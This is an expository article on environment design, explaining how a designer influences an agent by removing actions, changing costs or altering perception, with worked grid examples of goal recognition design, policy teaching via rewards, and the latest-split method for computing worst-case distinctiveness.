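# Environment Design as Influence over Another Agent

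## What does it mean to influence an agent by changing its environment?

Environment design means influencing what a person, robot or program does by changing the surroundings in which it makes decisions. The influencing party might move a wall, change a price or turn on a light, without giving orders or changing the other's preferences or way of reasoning. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of computer science that studies how to find sequences of actions that reach a goal, have worked on the problem under this name since 2008, and economists study several closely related problems.

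The usual example is an airport hall described by Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) in *Goal Recognition Design*. The hall has one entrance and two gates, one for domestic and one for international flights. For security reasons, the airport wants to know early which gate each passenger is heading for. Walking straight ahead is an equally good start towards either gate, so a passenger may go some distance before turning left or right and revealing the destination. A barrier just inside the entrance makes the passenger turn at once. Keren and colleagues also require that the shortest walk to each gate stay as short as it was, for the sake of what they call "user comfort". The airport therefore learns the destination sooner without telling passengers where to go or making them walk further.

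The passenger is the *agent*, the party whose decisions somebody wants to influence. Whoever puts up the barrier is the *designer* (called the "interested party" in the founding papers). The *observer* watches the agent's actions to infer its goal. The designer and observer may well be the same organisation, but they can be different, as when an architect lays out a hall that a security firm later watches. The definitions also don't specify whose side the designer is on. Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024) state explicitly in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* that the observer and agent could be competing, cooperating or indifferent.

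The observer is doing *goal recognition*. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021) defines this as inferring an agent's goal from a set of hypotheses, given a model of how the environment works and a sequence of observations of the agent's behaviour. Goal recognition takes place while the agent is acting, but the barrier went up beforehand, with no particular passenger in mind. Putting it up was *goal recognition design*, which means making limited changes to an environment so that agents' goals are easier to infer later. This is the best-studied kind of environment design.

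Most work in artificial intelligence designs the agent to suit the environment. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) sets out the general framework for designing the environment to influence the agent, and is concerned with cases where the designer cannot redesign the agent. A human agent has their own preferences and habits, and a physical robot's hardware limits what it can do and compute. The designer then has to take the agent's way of deciding as fixed and change the environment instead.

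### Plans, costs and a small grid

A *planning environment* consists of the states the world can be in, the available actions and their costs, a starting state, and a set of possible goals. In the simplest formalism, a state is a list of the facts that are true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be on the list before the agent can take the action, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. For example, when a robot moves from one cell of a floor to the next, the precondition is that the robot is in the first cell. The action deletes that fact and adds the fact that the robot is in the second cell.

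A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is an *optimal plan* if no other plan for the same goal has a lower cost. A goal may have many optimal plans. A *plan prefix* is the first *n* actions of a plan, which are the actions an observer has seen once the agent has moved *n* times.

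Pozanco and colleagues illustrate their definitions on a small grid version of the airport hall, and the examples from here on use the same grid. It has five columns and five rows, with cells written as (x, y). The agent starts at (2,0), in the middle of the bottom row. Goal G1 is the top left corner, (0,4), and goal G2 is the top right corner, (4,4). The agent can move one cell at a time up, down, left or right, and each move costs 1.

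To reach G1, the agent must move two columns left and four rows up, which takes at least 6 moves, and exactly 6 if it never doubles back. The same is true of G2, with right in place of left. The optimal plans for G1 therefore differ only in the order of two left moves and four up moves. Choosing which two of the six moves go left settles the order, so there are 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 optimal plans. The count can also be built up cell by cell. Each entry below gives the number of shortest routes from the start to that cell. Entries in the middle column and the bottom row are 1, and every other entry is the sum of the entry underneath and the neighbouring entry on the side of the middle column.

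| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 4 | 15 (G1) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 15 (G2) |
| y = 3 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| y = 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| y = 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| y = 0 | 1 | 1 | start | 1 | 1 |

That makes 30 optimal plans, 15 for each goal. The plans for G1 never enter the two right-hand columns and those for G2 never enter the two left-hand ones, so they share only the middle column. An agent that keeps to shortest routes can move up that column four times before it has to turn, and until then its behaviour fits both goals equally well. Worst-case distinctiveness measures how long an agent can keep its goal ambiguous in this way. The environment doesn't force this ambiguity, since an agent that steps left on its first move immediately reveals that its goal is G1.

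All of this rests on strong assumptions, including three that Keren and colleagues list: the agent acts optimally, every action has one certain outcome, and both sides can see everything. They adopted these as a first stage, and later work relaxes them. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead describe the environment by its states, its actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and the reward for each step. Their agent follows a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state and time, rather than a single plan. They chose this broader description because people systematically depart from optimal plans. Some, for instance, show present bias, giving immediate rewards more weight than a steady discount rate would. The grid's fifteen plans per goal are best read as describing an ideal walker,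 whom real walkers may or may not closely resemble.

### Removing actions, changing costs, changing perception

To change the agent's behavior, a designer can remove actions, raise or lower the penalty for taking them, or change what the agent perceives. The designer can try all three on one move in the grid, the upward move from the starting cell (2,0) to (2,1).

A designer can take an action away, as bollards do when they close a street to cars. Removing the upward move from the starting position eliminates ten of the fifteen plans for each goal. The five that remain all begin with a step to the side and still take six moves, so the agent loses some choice of route but no time. Most research on redesign considers only removals like this, though Pozanco and colleagues note that the definition of an environment allows a designer to add or remove any element. Kasumba and colleagues also let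 the designer unblock cells and, in a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*, move the pots, counters and ingredients, provided the agent can still reach everything.

Changing a cost or a reward leaves every action available. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a teacher who hands out gold stars to pupils for checking their answers. The pupils could always check, but now they have more reason to. On the grid, the designer might leave the upward move in place and raise its cost from 1 to 2, for example by laying a patch of rough floor. The ten plans that begin by going up now cost 7 and the five that begin sideways still cost 6, so an optimal agent acts exactly as it would if a barrier blocked that move. But an agent willing to accept a plan that costs one-sixth more than the best can still go straight up, which the barrier would have prevented. Whether the two redesigns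 are interchangeable thus depends on how close to optimal the agent is, which is an empirical question.

The remaining option is to change what the agent perceives. When a navigation app shows a traffic jam, fewer drivers take that road, though the road itself has not changed. Zhang and colleagues mention changing the lighting to perturb the plans a robot generates. On the grid, suppose the designer hangs a screen that makes the open passage above the start look like a wall. All fifteen plans per goal still exist and still cost 6. An agent that plans from what it sees will find only the five that begin sideways, but an agent with an accurate map will ignore the screen. This example involves deception, but influence through perception need not. A sign that gives true walking times to each gate also changes what passengers know and may change where they walk. Zhang and colleagues assume in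 their model that the agent fully perceives everything relevant to its decision, but they note in a footnote that its decisions could instead depend on its perceptual inputs.

Real redesigns often mix these. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a website operator makes it easier to upload content and displays one kind of content more prominently. The first change lowers a cost, and the second works at least partly by changing what users notice. A separate research tradition makes a very similar division. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, surveys Russian work since 1969 on how a governing body steers its subordinates, and lists the forms of control as a planning procedure, an incentive scheme, constraints and information. (Novikov discloses that he used large language models to collect and systematise his material, so the survey is safer as a guide to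 categories than as an authority on particular results.) Constraints, incentives and information correspond closely to removed actions, altered costs and altered perception. The planning procedure, in which the governing body assigns plans based on what its subordinates report, has no counterpart on the grid.

Whether removing an agent's actions counts as influence or compulsion seems to be a matter of degree, ranging from blocking one of fifteen routes to leaving only one. A barrier compels an agent in a way that a reward does not. Keren and colleagues compare their removals to a social law that makes certain actions illegal, and they concede that the technique applies only where somebody can control the agent's behaviour. The usual argument for still calling this influence is that the agent still chooses. Pozanco and colleagues count a redesign as a solution only if every goal remains reachable.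 That protects the agent's choice of goal but gives its choice of route much less protection, because a designer could remove actions until only one plan per goal was left, which would effectively dictate the route.

### Mechanism design, contracts and information design

Economists have long studied how one party can shape another's choices, and three of their fields are similar enough to environment design to be confused with it.

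In *mechanism design*, the designer sets the rules of a game, such as an auction, to draw out the participants' private information. *The Complexity of Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2020) describes the standard case, in which a seller wants as much revenue as possible but does not know what the buyers are willing to pay. According to Zhang and colleagues, a mechanism collects private information so that a centre can make a good decision for the whole system, whereas in environment design the agent decides how to act and the designer infers its preferences by watching it over repeated encounters.

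Environment design and mechanism design overlap. Keren and colleagues remark that goal recognition design can be seen as a mechanism design problem. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines environment design as modifying configurations to guide behaviour towards a target, and mechanism design as devising the rules of a game to bring about a desired outcome. On a grid, where the permitted moves are the rules, deleting a move fits both definitions.

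*Contract theory*, or principal-agent theory, studies how to pay someone for work one cannot watch. The principal sees only the result, so the payment has to depend on it. For example, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, ask whether a brand should pay a social media influencer a flat fee or by the number of views or sales. In their worked example, moderate effort produces the middling result half the time and greater effort produces it one time in six, so a principal who sees that result cannot be sure how much effort was made. Zhang and colleagues mostly assume that the designer can observe the agent's decisions, which removes this difficulty, and they let the designer change many things besides payment.

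*Information design* changes only the signals. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, describe a designer who cannot change outcomes or force anyone's choice, and who works entirely by committing in advance to a rule for what the players will learn. For example, a doctor who selects a diagnostic test does not know the patient's condition but decides how precisely the result will reveal it. Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *Informational Design of Dynamic Multi-Agent System*, contrast information design with mechanism design, in which the designer changes the rules and takes the information as given.

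Bayesian persuasion is information design with one sender and one receiver, who begin with the same beliefs. The receiver knows the sender's signalling rule, sees the signal, revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the action that now looks best. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) treats this as a formal model of a nudge, because the available actions and their payoffs stay unchanged. Information design is therefore the closest counterpart to a change in perception, except that its receiver knows how the signals are generated. The screen on the grid, by contrast, works only on an agent that takes it at face value.

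A designer may also hold several of these powers at once. Bergemann and Morris class pure information design as a special case of mechanism design, in which the designer has given up control over outcomes. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2026) treats the two as near mirror images in the case of a seller with a fixed stock of goods of varying quality. Depending on the details, full separation of the buyers can be best when the seller controls only the menu, and full disclosure to them can be best when the seller controls only the information. When the seller controls both, it is always best to leave buyers less than completely informed about how much they value the goods. This result does not automatically carry over to an airport hall, but it suggests that one cannot predict what a designer who controls both walls and signs will do by studying each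 separately.

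## How does a designer find the change that produces the decision it wants?

A designer that knows which decision it wants from an agent has to work backwards to a change in the environment that would lead the agent to make it. Researchers first studied a narrow form of this problem, *policy teaching*, in which the designer can only offer rewards. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives the example of a child walking home from school. School and home are in opposite corners of a four-by-four grid. A park is two steps from school, and without any incentive the child goes there and stays. The parents want the child to come home, preferably without stopping at the park, and can offer small rewards such as money for a snack on the way.

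Zhang and Parkes model the walk as a Markov decision process, the standard name for the kind of description Kasumba and colleagues use. Each step counts for 0.7 times as much as the one before. If every step in the park is worth 1 to the child, staying forever is worth 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 and so on, or about 3.3, while reaching home brings a single reward between 1 and 2. The parents have to make up the difference by rewarding the child for being in particular places. They cannot punish the child, and the total reward they expect to give, discounted in the same way, has to stay within a budget.

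Suppose the parents have already settled on one policy, such as walking straight home. Finding the cheapest payments that induce it is fairly easy. A fixed policy determines how often the child will be in each place, so the value of following it is a weighted sum of the rewards in those places. The policy is the child's best one if, in every state and for every alternative action,

value of the policy's action ≥ value of the alternative + ε,

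where ε is a small margin that rules out ties. These inequalities are linear in the payments. Minimising the expected payment subject to them is therefore a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) sets out this program. If it has no solution, no affordable payments will induce the policy by that margin.

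Usually, though, the parents would be happy with many policies and don't know which of them they can afford. Finding the best affordable one is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. Zhang and Parkes prove this by showing that the task contains the knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Suppose the parents have 6 to spend and three chores they want done. They must pay the child 4, 3 and 3 to make up for the effort, and the chores are worth 7, 5 and 5 to them. The first chore gives the most value for money, but paying for it leaves only 2, too little for either of the others. The other two together use up the budget and are worth 10.

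With three chores, the parents can check every combination. A map with 20 states and 5 actions has 5²⁰ policies, or about 95 trillion, which is too many to check one by one. Zhang and Parkes instead used a mixed integer program, which is a linear program with some unknowns restricted to whole numbers (here 0 or 1, to record which action the child takes in each state). Solving it on a desktop computer took about 20 seconds with 16 states and four to seven minutes with 20 states, and the time appeared to grow exponentially.

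*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies a designer who only wants to keep an agent away from forbidden actions and doesn't mind what it does otherwise. This is harder than forcing one exact policy. There can be exponentially many acceptable policies, and even finding a nearly optimal change is NP-hard. The difficulty disappears if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately.

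More recently, researchers have looked for special cases that allow good approximations. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for tree-shaped problems, where each state can be reached from only one earlier state. If the designer is willing to exceed its budget by a small fraction, the algorithm finds rewards at least as good for the designer as the best ones within the original budget. The hardness result is therefore a reason to expect trouble with large, irregular environments, but a weak argument against redesigning small ones.

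### The six components of an environment design problem

In 2009, Zhang and colleagues generalised policy teaching beyond changes to rewards. They describe an environment design problem using six components. The table gives their example of a website whose designer wants users to contribute, next to a simpler case in which the designer wants an agent to choose route B over route A.

| Component | Website | Two routes |
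|---|---|---|
| Environment | The site as it stands | The routes and what it costs to use them |
| Agent model | The user's preferences and free time, and a rule: do whatever gives the most utility | Costs of 3 for A and 5 for B, and a rule: take the cheaper route |
| Environment change | Adding, removing or moving parts of the interface | A subsidy on B |
| Admissibility condition | Stay within the template and keep the main parts | Spend no more than the budget |
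| Transition function | How the interface looks after a change | B's cost falls by the amount of the subsidy |
| Goal function | Value of the user's time and contributions | Positive if the agent takes B, otherwise 0 |

The agent model has two parts. The parameters θ are the agent's preferences and capabilities. The agent function *f* is the rule that turns those parameters and the environment into a decision, or into a set of equally good decisions. Zhang and colleagues assume throughout that the designer knows *f*, but not always that it knows θ.

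The transition function, *F*, takes an environment and a change and returns the altered environment. (It differs from the transition probabilities in a Markov decision process, which describe what happens when the agent acts.) Making no change is always admissible. Whether a change is admissible can depend on what the agent does, because a subsidy costs nothing if nobody collects it.

The goal function, *G*, can include the cost of the change and, if the designer is altruistic, the agent's own welfare. Planning researchers tend to define environment design more narrowly. Pozanco and colleagues, for instance, describe it as affecting another agent's decisions by applying a minimal set of changes. In the 2009 framework, a designer may prefer small changes, but it may also be indifferent to the size of admissible changes.

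### When the designer knows the agent's preferences

In the *static* case, the designer knows θ, so it can predict how the agent will respond to any change. In the two-route example, a subsidy of *s* lowers the cost of B to 5 − *s*. The agent prefers B if 5 − *s* is less than 3, so the subsidy has to be above 2. With a budget of 1.5, the designer can lower the cost of B only to 3.5. The agent still takes A, so the designer has no reason to change anything.

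A subsidy of exactly 2 makes the routes equally good. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent then picks whichever is worse for the designer, because the designer doesn't know how the agent breaks ties. The designer's problem is thus to choose the admissible change Δ that gives

max over Δ of [ min of *G*(*x*, Δ) over all decisions *x* in *f*(θ, *F*(*e*, Δ)) ],

where *e* is the original environment. The inner minimum is the worst outcome among the decisions that the agent finds equally good, and the designer makes that worst outcome as good as it can.

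Ben-Porat and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour, so a subsidy of 2 is enough. The assumption matters because two almost identical offers can have completely different results in these problems. A subsidy of 1.99 has no effect on the agent's decision, but one of 2.01 produces the decision the designer wants. Under the pessimistic assumption, there is no smallest subsidy that works, since any amount above 2 is enough and the designer can always offer slightly less while staying above 2. This is why the programs in this literature include a small margin.

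The designer first has to describe every combination of preferences and environment in which the desired decision is among the agent's best. Zhang and colleagues call this set the *inverse feasible space* of the decision. For route B, it contains every combination in which B is at least as good for the agent as A. The designer can't alter the preferences, so it looks for an admissible change to the environment that brings the combination into this space, far enough inside to rule out a tie.

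This kind of reasoning predates environment design. *Inverse Optimization* (Ahuja and Orlin, 2001) starts from an optimisation problem and a solution that may not be optimal, and asks for the smallest change in the costs that would make that solution optimal. The answer depends on how one measures the change. The smallest total change across the two routes is 2, which the designer can make by subsidising B, charging for A or splitting the amount between them. To keep the largest single change as small as possible, the designer can raise A by 1 and lower B by 1, so that both cost 4. All of these changes leave the routes tied, which is enough for inverse optimisation because it requires only that B be optimal. Environment design needs a slightly larger change to break the tie.

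Whether a designer can succeed may also depend on the admissibility condition. A designer with only 1.5 to spend on subsidies would succeed if it could also charge just over 0.5 for route A. Policy teaching forbids punishments, so it rules out this charge.

The survey *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) defines the field more broadly, to include finding constraints as well as costs that make a decision optimal. *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (2025) considers problems with several acceptable target solutions. This is closer to most designers' situation, but the results on policy teaching show that having more acceptable outcomes can make the search harder.

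Zhang and colleagues work out the static case in detail for an agent that solves a linear program. The agent chooses how much of each activity to do to minimise its total cost, within linear constraints. Each activity has an internal cost, such as the agent's dislike of it, and an external cost, such as a fare or a travel time. The designer can change only the external costs, within a limit for each activity and a limit on the total.

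The method relies on the standard fact that a decision in a linear program is optimal if and only if one can assign the constraints prices that meet certain conditions involving the decision's costs. These conditions are linear in both the prices and the costs, so the designer can treat the prices and the cost changes as unknowns in a single linear program. To exclude ties, the designer also requires the desired decision to stay optimal when any one cost rises or falls slightly. In the two-route example, a tolerance of 0.1 in the costs gives a subsidy just above 2.1. If the designer wants one particular decision and its goal function is linear, it can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning the computation grows only moderately with the number of activities and constraints.

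### When the designer has to learn the preferences

In the *dynamic* case, the designer doesn't fully know θ. Zhang and Parkes object to asking the agent about it, because such questions can be hard to answer accurately and a designer who cannot force an agent to act can hardly force it to answer questions.

Watching the agent in an unchanged environment doesn't show the designer how large a change to make. If the agent takes route A, the designer learns that the agent prefers A, but not by how much, and so can't tell how large a subsidy would get the agent to switch routes. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a customer buying a car, for whom a five-dollar discount would be too small to matter.

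Their solution is *active indirect elicitation*. The designer makes a change, watches the response and discards any preferences that are inconsistent with it. Zhang and colleagues combine this with a binary search for the best value the designer can obtain:

1. The designer sets a target value halfway between a lower and an upper limit.
2. From the preferences it has not yet ruled out, it picks a candidate and a change that would reach the target if that candidate were true.
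3. It makes the change, observes the agent's decision and discards every candidate that is inconsistent with the decision. If it has reached the target, it records the change and raises the lower limit. Otherwise it returns to step 2.
4. If no remaining candidate could reach the target, it lowers the upper limit to the target and sets a new one.

Suppose a trip by route B is worth 8 to the designer, less any subsidy, and a trip by route A is worth 0. The designer can offer subsidies from 0 to 8 in steps of 0.5. As before, B costs the agent 2 more than A, but the designer knows only that the difference is a whole number from 1 to 10, which gives ten candidates. It will accept a result within 1 of the best possible, so it starts with limits of 1 and 8 and a target of 4.5.

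The designer first guesses that the difference is 1 and offers 1.5. Route B now costs the agent 3.5, so the agent stays on A, and the designer discards the guess. It next guesses 2 and offers 2.5. The agent takes B, which rules out every difference from 3 to 10, and the designer gets 5.5, which beats the target. The designer now considers only values of at least 6.5, so it next targets 7.25, halfway between 6.5 and 8. To reach that, it would have to offer 0.75 or less, which is too little to move the agent if the difference is 2, the only remaining candidate. The same is true of every target down to 6.5, so the designer keeps the subsidy of 2.5 after two rounds with the agent.

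It won't always be this lucky. For a finite set of candidates, Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is at most

⌈log₂⌈(*G*ᵤ − *G*ₗ) / κ⌉⌉ + number of candidates,

where *G*ᵤ and *G*ₗ are the highest and lowest possible goal values, κ is the tolerance and the brackets mean rounding up. Here the range is 8, the tolerance is 1 and log₂ 8 = 3, so the designer needs at most 3 + 10 = 13 rounds. The reason is that every round either reaches a target, which can happen at most three times, or eliminates at least the candidate the designer has just tried.

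The bound is not very useful if there are millions of candidates, and real preferences usually vary continuously. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by having the designer consider only decisions that would stay optimal if the agent's preferences were slightly different. Each wrong guess eliminates a small box of preferences around it, and finitely many boxes cover the whole space. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters. With three parameters, each ranging over 100 times the width of a box, the number of boxes can run into the millions.

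A better strategy is to use the centre of mass of the remaining possible preferences as the guess. If these preferences form a convex set (one without holes or dents), any cut through the centre removes at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%. For the same three parameters and the same three possible targets, the bound falls to 96 rounds. The guarantee is somewhat weaker, because the method compares its result only with decisions that the agent would still make under a larger error in the preferences.

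In simulations the search was faster than these bounds suggest. Zhang and Parkes tested several ways of choosing guesses on the child's walk home. The best one looked for a guess well inside the set of remaining preferences, and for rewards that would make the desired policy clearly better than the alternatives, so that a failure would rule out many preferences. It averaged fewer than 7 rounds for every problem size they tried. Each average covers only ten random instances, and the simulated child followed the assumed decision rule exactly. The results are evidence that the search is efficient if the model of the agent is right, but the simulations didn't test whether the model is right for real children.

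The designer only has to find a change that produces the decision it wants, so it can stop before it knows the agent's preferences. Other systems alter an environment to learn preferences for their own sake. *CRED* (2026), for example, searches for an environment in which a choice between two courses of action would reveal as much as possible about preferences, then asks for a choice between them.

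Zhang and Parkes argue that the designer can use the same procedure when it changes the available actions or their effects, not only when it changes the rewards. The agent's response still rules out some preferences. However, finding environments that would induce a given policy may take far more computation than finding payments that would.

### What the designer must already know about the agent

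The method's main assumptions are that the designer knows the agent's decision rule, that the agent perceives everything relevant to its decision, and that the agent doesn't anticipate later changes. An agent that anticipated them might refuse 2.5 in the hope of being offered 3.5. *Learning to Lead* (2025) addresses this problem by giving a far-sighted agent reasons to report as a short-sighted one would. Policy teaching also assumes that the designer sees the agent's whole policy, but *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extends it to partial observations.

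The designer needs to know the agent's decision rule to interpret its choices. Suppose that in the second round above the agent takes route A by mistake, despite the subsidy of 2.5. The designer concludes that the difference can't be 2 and permanently discards the true candidate. It then guesses 3, offers 3.5 and sees the agent take B. No remaining candidate allows a better result, so it settles on 3.5 and pays 1 too much on every later trip. Zhang and Parkes say that an agent who can almost plan perfectly poses no major problem, but they give no experiment to support this, and people's departures from the assumed rule are often systematic.

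*Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (Liu, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly a designer can do when it cannot predict responses. In the paper's example, the designer faces a stream of agents of two types and can add a reward to one of three options, which are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to it. Without a reward, 40% of the agents choose the worthless option and 60% choose the middle one. Both types are indifferent between their usual choice and the best option at the same reward, somewhere between 0.70 and 0.71. At exactly that reward, only the agents who usually choose the worthless option switch, because the two types break ties differently, and the designer gets at least 0.416 per round on average. With a slightly smaller reward nobody switches, and with a slightly larger one everybody does, including the agents who would have chosen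 the middle option without a reward. In both cases the designer gets at most 0.3.

No finite number of trials is certain to find the exact reward, so in the worst case the designer keeps losing at least 0.116 per round indefinitely. This happens even though the designer knows that the agents maximise their own utility and lacks only the point at which they switch. If it knew how each type responds to every reward, its average loss would shrink towards zero, even without knowing which type will arrive next. The average loss would also shrink towards zero if the designer didn't know the responses but they changed gradually with the reward. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in the continuous case because their guarantee excludes decisions that a tiny difference in preferences would change.

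If the agent doesn't perceive the change, the designer makes a different mistake. Suppose the subsidy appears only on a sign that the agent doesn't read, so the agent takes route A whatever the designer offers. After each refusal the designer rules out more of the smaller differences, until it concludes that the agent dislikes B too much for any worthwhile subsidy to succeed. A subsidy of 2.5 on a larger sign would have been enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest defining the decision rule over what the agent perceives, which would fix the model, but the designer would then have to know what the agent notices. It can't learn this from the refusals alone, because an agent that read every offer and hated route B would behave the same way.

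## How can a redesign make an agent reveal its goal sooner?

In goal recognition design, the designer wants the agent's actions to reveal its goal early, whatever that goal is. To compare redesigns, the designer needs a measure of how long an agent can act before an observer can tell which goal it is pursuing.

Keren and colleagues call a sequence of actions *non-distinctive* if it is the start of an optimal plan for at least two goals, and *distinctive* otherwise. On the grid, "up, up" is non-distinctive because it starts a shortest route to either top corner. "Up, left" is distinctive because no shortest route to G2 includes a move left. Their measure, the *worst-case distinctiveness* (wcd) of an environment, is the length of its longest non-distinctive sequence.

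The grid has a wcd of 4, because shortest routes to the two goals share only the four upward moves in the middle column. Once a sequence is distinctive, further actions can't make it ambiguous again. An optimal agent's walk therefore starts with an ambiguous stretch, which may be empty, and continues with one that fits only one goal. An observer who has seen an optimal agent take more than wcd actions always knows its goal.

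The designer can shorten the ambiguous stretch by removing one upward move from the middle column. The effect depends on which one it removes.

| Upward move removed | wcd | Shortest routes left to each goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 15 |
| (2,3) to (2,4) | 3 | 14 |
| (2,2) to (2,3) | 2 | 12 |
| (2,1) to (2,2) | 1 | 9 |
| (2,0) to (2,1) | 0 | 5 |

Both goals stay 6 moves away in every row. Keren and colleagues choose the barrier at the entrance, which lowers wcd the most but also removes the most routes. The measure does not count that loss, so a designer who cares about the agent's choice of route needs a separate constraint to protect it.

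### Computing worst-case distinctiveness

On such a small grid, one can find wcd by eye. In general, the calculation has to account for every optimal plan for every goal, and there can be an enormous number of them.

Keren and colleagues first adapted breadth-first search, which examines all sequences of one action, then all of two, and so on. For each sequence, the program checks which goals the agent could still be pursuing by an optimal plan. On the grid, a goal fits if the moves so far plus the fewest moves left to reach it equal the fewest moves from the start, which is 6 for both goals. If the agent starts by moving left, it is 5 moves from G1, for a total of 6, but 7 moves from G2, for a total of 8. Only G1 fits, so the program discards the sequence. If the agent starts by moving up, it is 5 moves from either goal, so the program keeps the sequence and extends it. The program examines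 18 sequences before it has none left to extend, and the longest one it keeps has four moves.

Discarding distinctive sequences saves a lot of work, but the program still has to solve a planning problem for each remaining goal whenever it examines a sequence, which comes to 36 problems for this tiny grid.

Their second method, *latest-split*, needs only one. It translates the question into an ordinary planning problem, a step known as compilation, so that existing planning software can answer it. The translated problem has two copies of the agent, both at the start, one bound for G1 and the other for G2. The copies can only move together until they take a free action called a split, after which they can only move separately.

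A separate move costs 1. A joint move costs 2 − ε, where ε is a small discount for moving together. If the copies go up the middle column together for *k* moves and then split, the whole plan costs

*k*(2 − ε) + 2(6 − *k*) = 12 − *k*ε.

With a discount of 0.1 per joint move, splitting at the start costs 12, splitting after three moves costs 11.7 and splitting after four costs 11.6. The planner minimizes cost, so it delays the split as long as possible. The number of joint moves before that split is the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd). Without the discount, all these plans would cost 12, and the planner could return one with an earlier split.

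The discount has to be small enough that the copies never gain by leaving their shortest routes to stay together. When every action costs 1, a detour adds at least 1 to the total cost. Two copies on shortest routes can't share more moves than the nearer goal requires, which is 6 here, so a discount below 1/6 keeps the sum of all the discounts below 1, and no detour can lower the total cost. The copies can actually share only four moves, so a limit of 1/4 would also work, but that number isn't known until wcd has been computed. Even 1/4 is stricter than necessary on this grid, because a fifth joint move would add 2 to the cost and bring only one more discount.

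With more than two goals, the program applies latest-split to each pair and takes the largest result. Ten goals make 45 pairs, so the program solves 45 planning problems. Putting ten copies into a single problem would be much worse, because the planner would need 1,023 versions of each action, one for every group of copies that might move together.

Keren and colleagues compared the two methods on 710 problems from four standard benchmarks. In grid navigation, latest-split took 0.4 seconds on average and the breadth-first search took 20.3. In logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, latest-split took 27.5 seconds and the breadth-first search took 59.6. Other researchers have since found faster methods for particular cases. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) reports that a logic-programming method by Son and colleagues takes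 up to 30% less time than latest-split, but it only works when the agent is optimal and the observer can see its every action. Kasumba and colleagues instead train a machine-learning model to predict wcd.

### Finding the smallest redesign

Keren and colleagues' designer seeks the lowest wcd possible while still keeping every goal's optimal cost the same. If several redesigns achieve this, the designer chooses the one that removes the fewest actions.

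Requiring optimal costs to stay the same spares the agent longer journeys and also prevents removals from raising wcd. Suppose the designer removes both the upward move and the left move from the start. Every agent then has to begin by going right. The shortest route to G1 grows from 6 moves to 8, and agents bound for either goal can go right once and up four times before their routes have to separate. This raises wcd from 4 to 5. It can't happen if optimal costs stay the same, because a removal can then delete optimal plans but can't create new ones.

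The simplest search tries removing each move on its own, then every pair of moves, and so on. The grid has 40 pairs of neighbouring cells, and the agent can cross between them in either direction, so there are 80 possible moves. The search therefore has 80 single removals and 3,160 pairs to try.

Most of these can't help. When latest-split computes wcd, it also returns a pair of plans that share the longest ambiguous stretch. On the grid, one plan goes up four times and then left twice, and the other goes up four times and then right twice. If a removal leaves both plans intact, wcd stays at 4. The *pruned search* therefore tries removing only the eight moves in these plans. If a removal raises the cost of a goal, the search also abandons every larger set that contains it, since no further removal could bring the cost back down. Removing one of the eight moves, the upward move from the start,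 brings wcd to 0 and ends the search.

The table gives Keren and colleagues' results from 2014, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The last two columns are for the pruned search, and the average reduction seems to include only the problems that improved.

| Benchmark | Finished, trying all sets | Finished, pruned | wcd reduced | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 9% | 95% | 21% | 3.45 |
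| Grid with locks and keys | 44% | 85% | 47% | 3.36 |
| Logistics | 22% | 86% | 14% | 3.46 |
| Stacking blocks to spell words | 11% | 63% | 9% | 1 |

Pruning makes the search more practical, and the gain can be large where redesign works. But in most of the problems, the search found no improvement. Under the cost rule, a designer can only remove some of an agent's optimal plans. If an environment has just one optimal plan for each goal, the designer can't remove any.

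A designer can also restrict an action without removing it. In 2019, Keren and colleagues included *action conditioning* among the changes a designer can make. It allows an action only after the agent has met a further requirement. On the grid, an agent bound for G1 might first have to collect a key from the bottom left corner. It would then have to start by going left, which no optimal agent bound for G2 does, so wcd would fall to 0. The agent could still reach G1 in 6 moves, but by only one of the original fifteen shortest routes. Agents bound for G2 would keep all fifteen of theirs, whereas the barrier leaves five for each goal.

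Keren and colleagues tried removal and conditioning on eight benchmarks, with at most four changes per problem. In grid navigation they lowered wcd in 82% of the problems, but the average reduction across all the grid problems was only 1.29, from a starting average of about 10. Each grid problem had only two goals, which probably makes improvement easier than in the 2014 tests, where the number of goals varied. In the computer intrusion and astronaut maintenance benchmarks, they couldn't lower wcd at all when the observer could already see everything.

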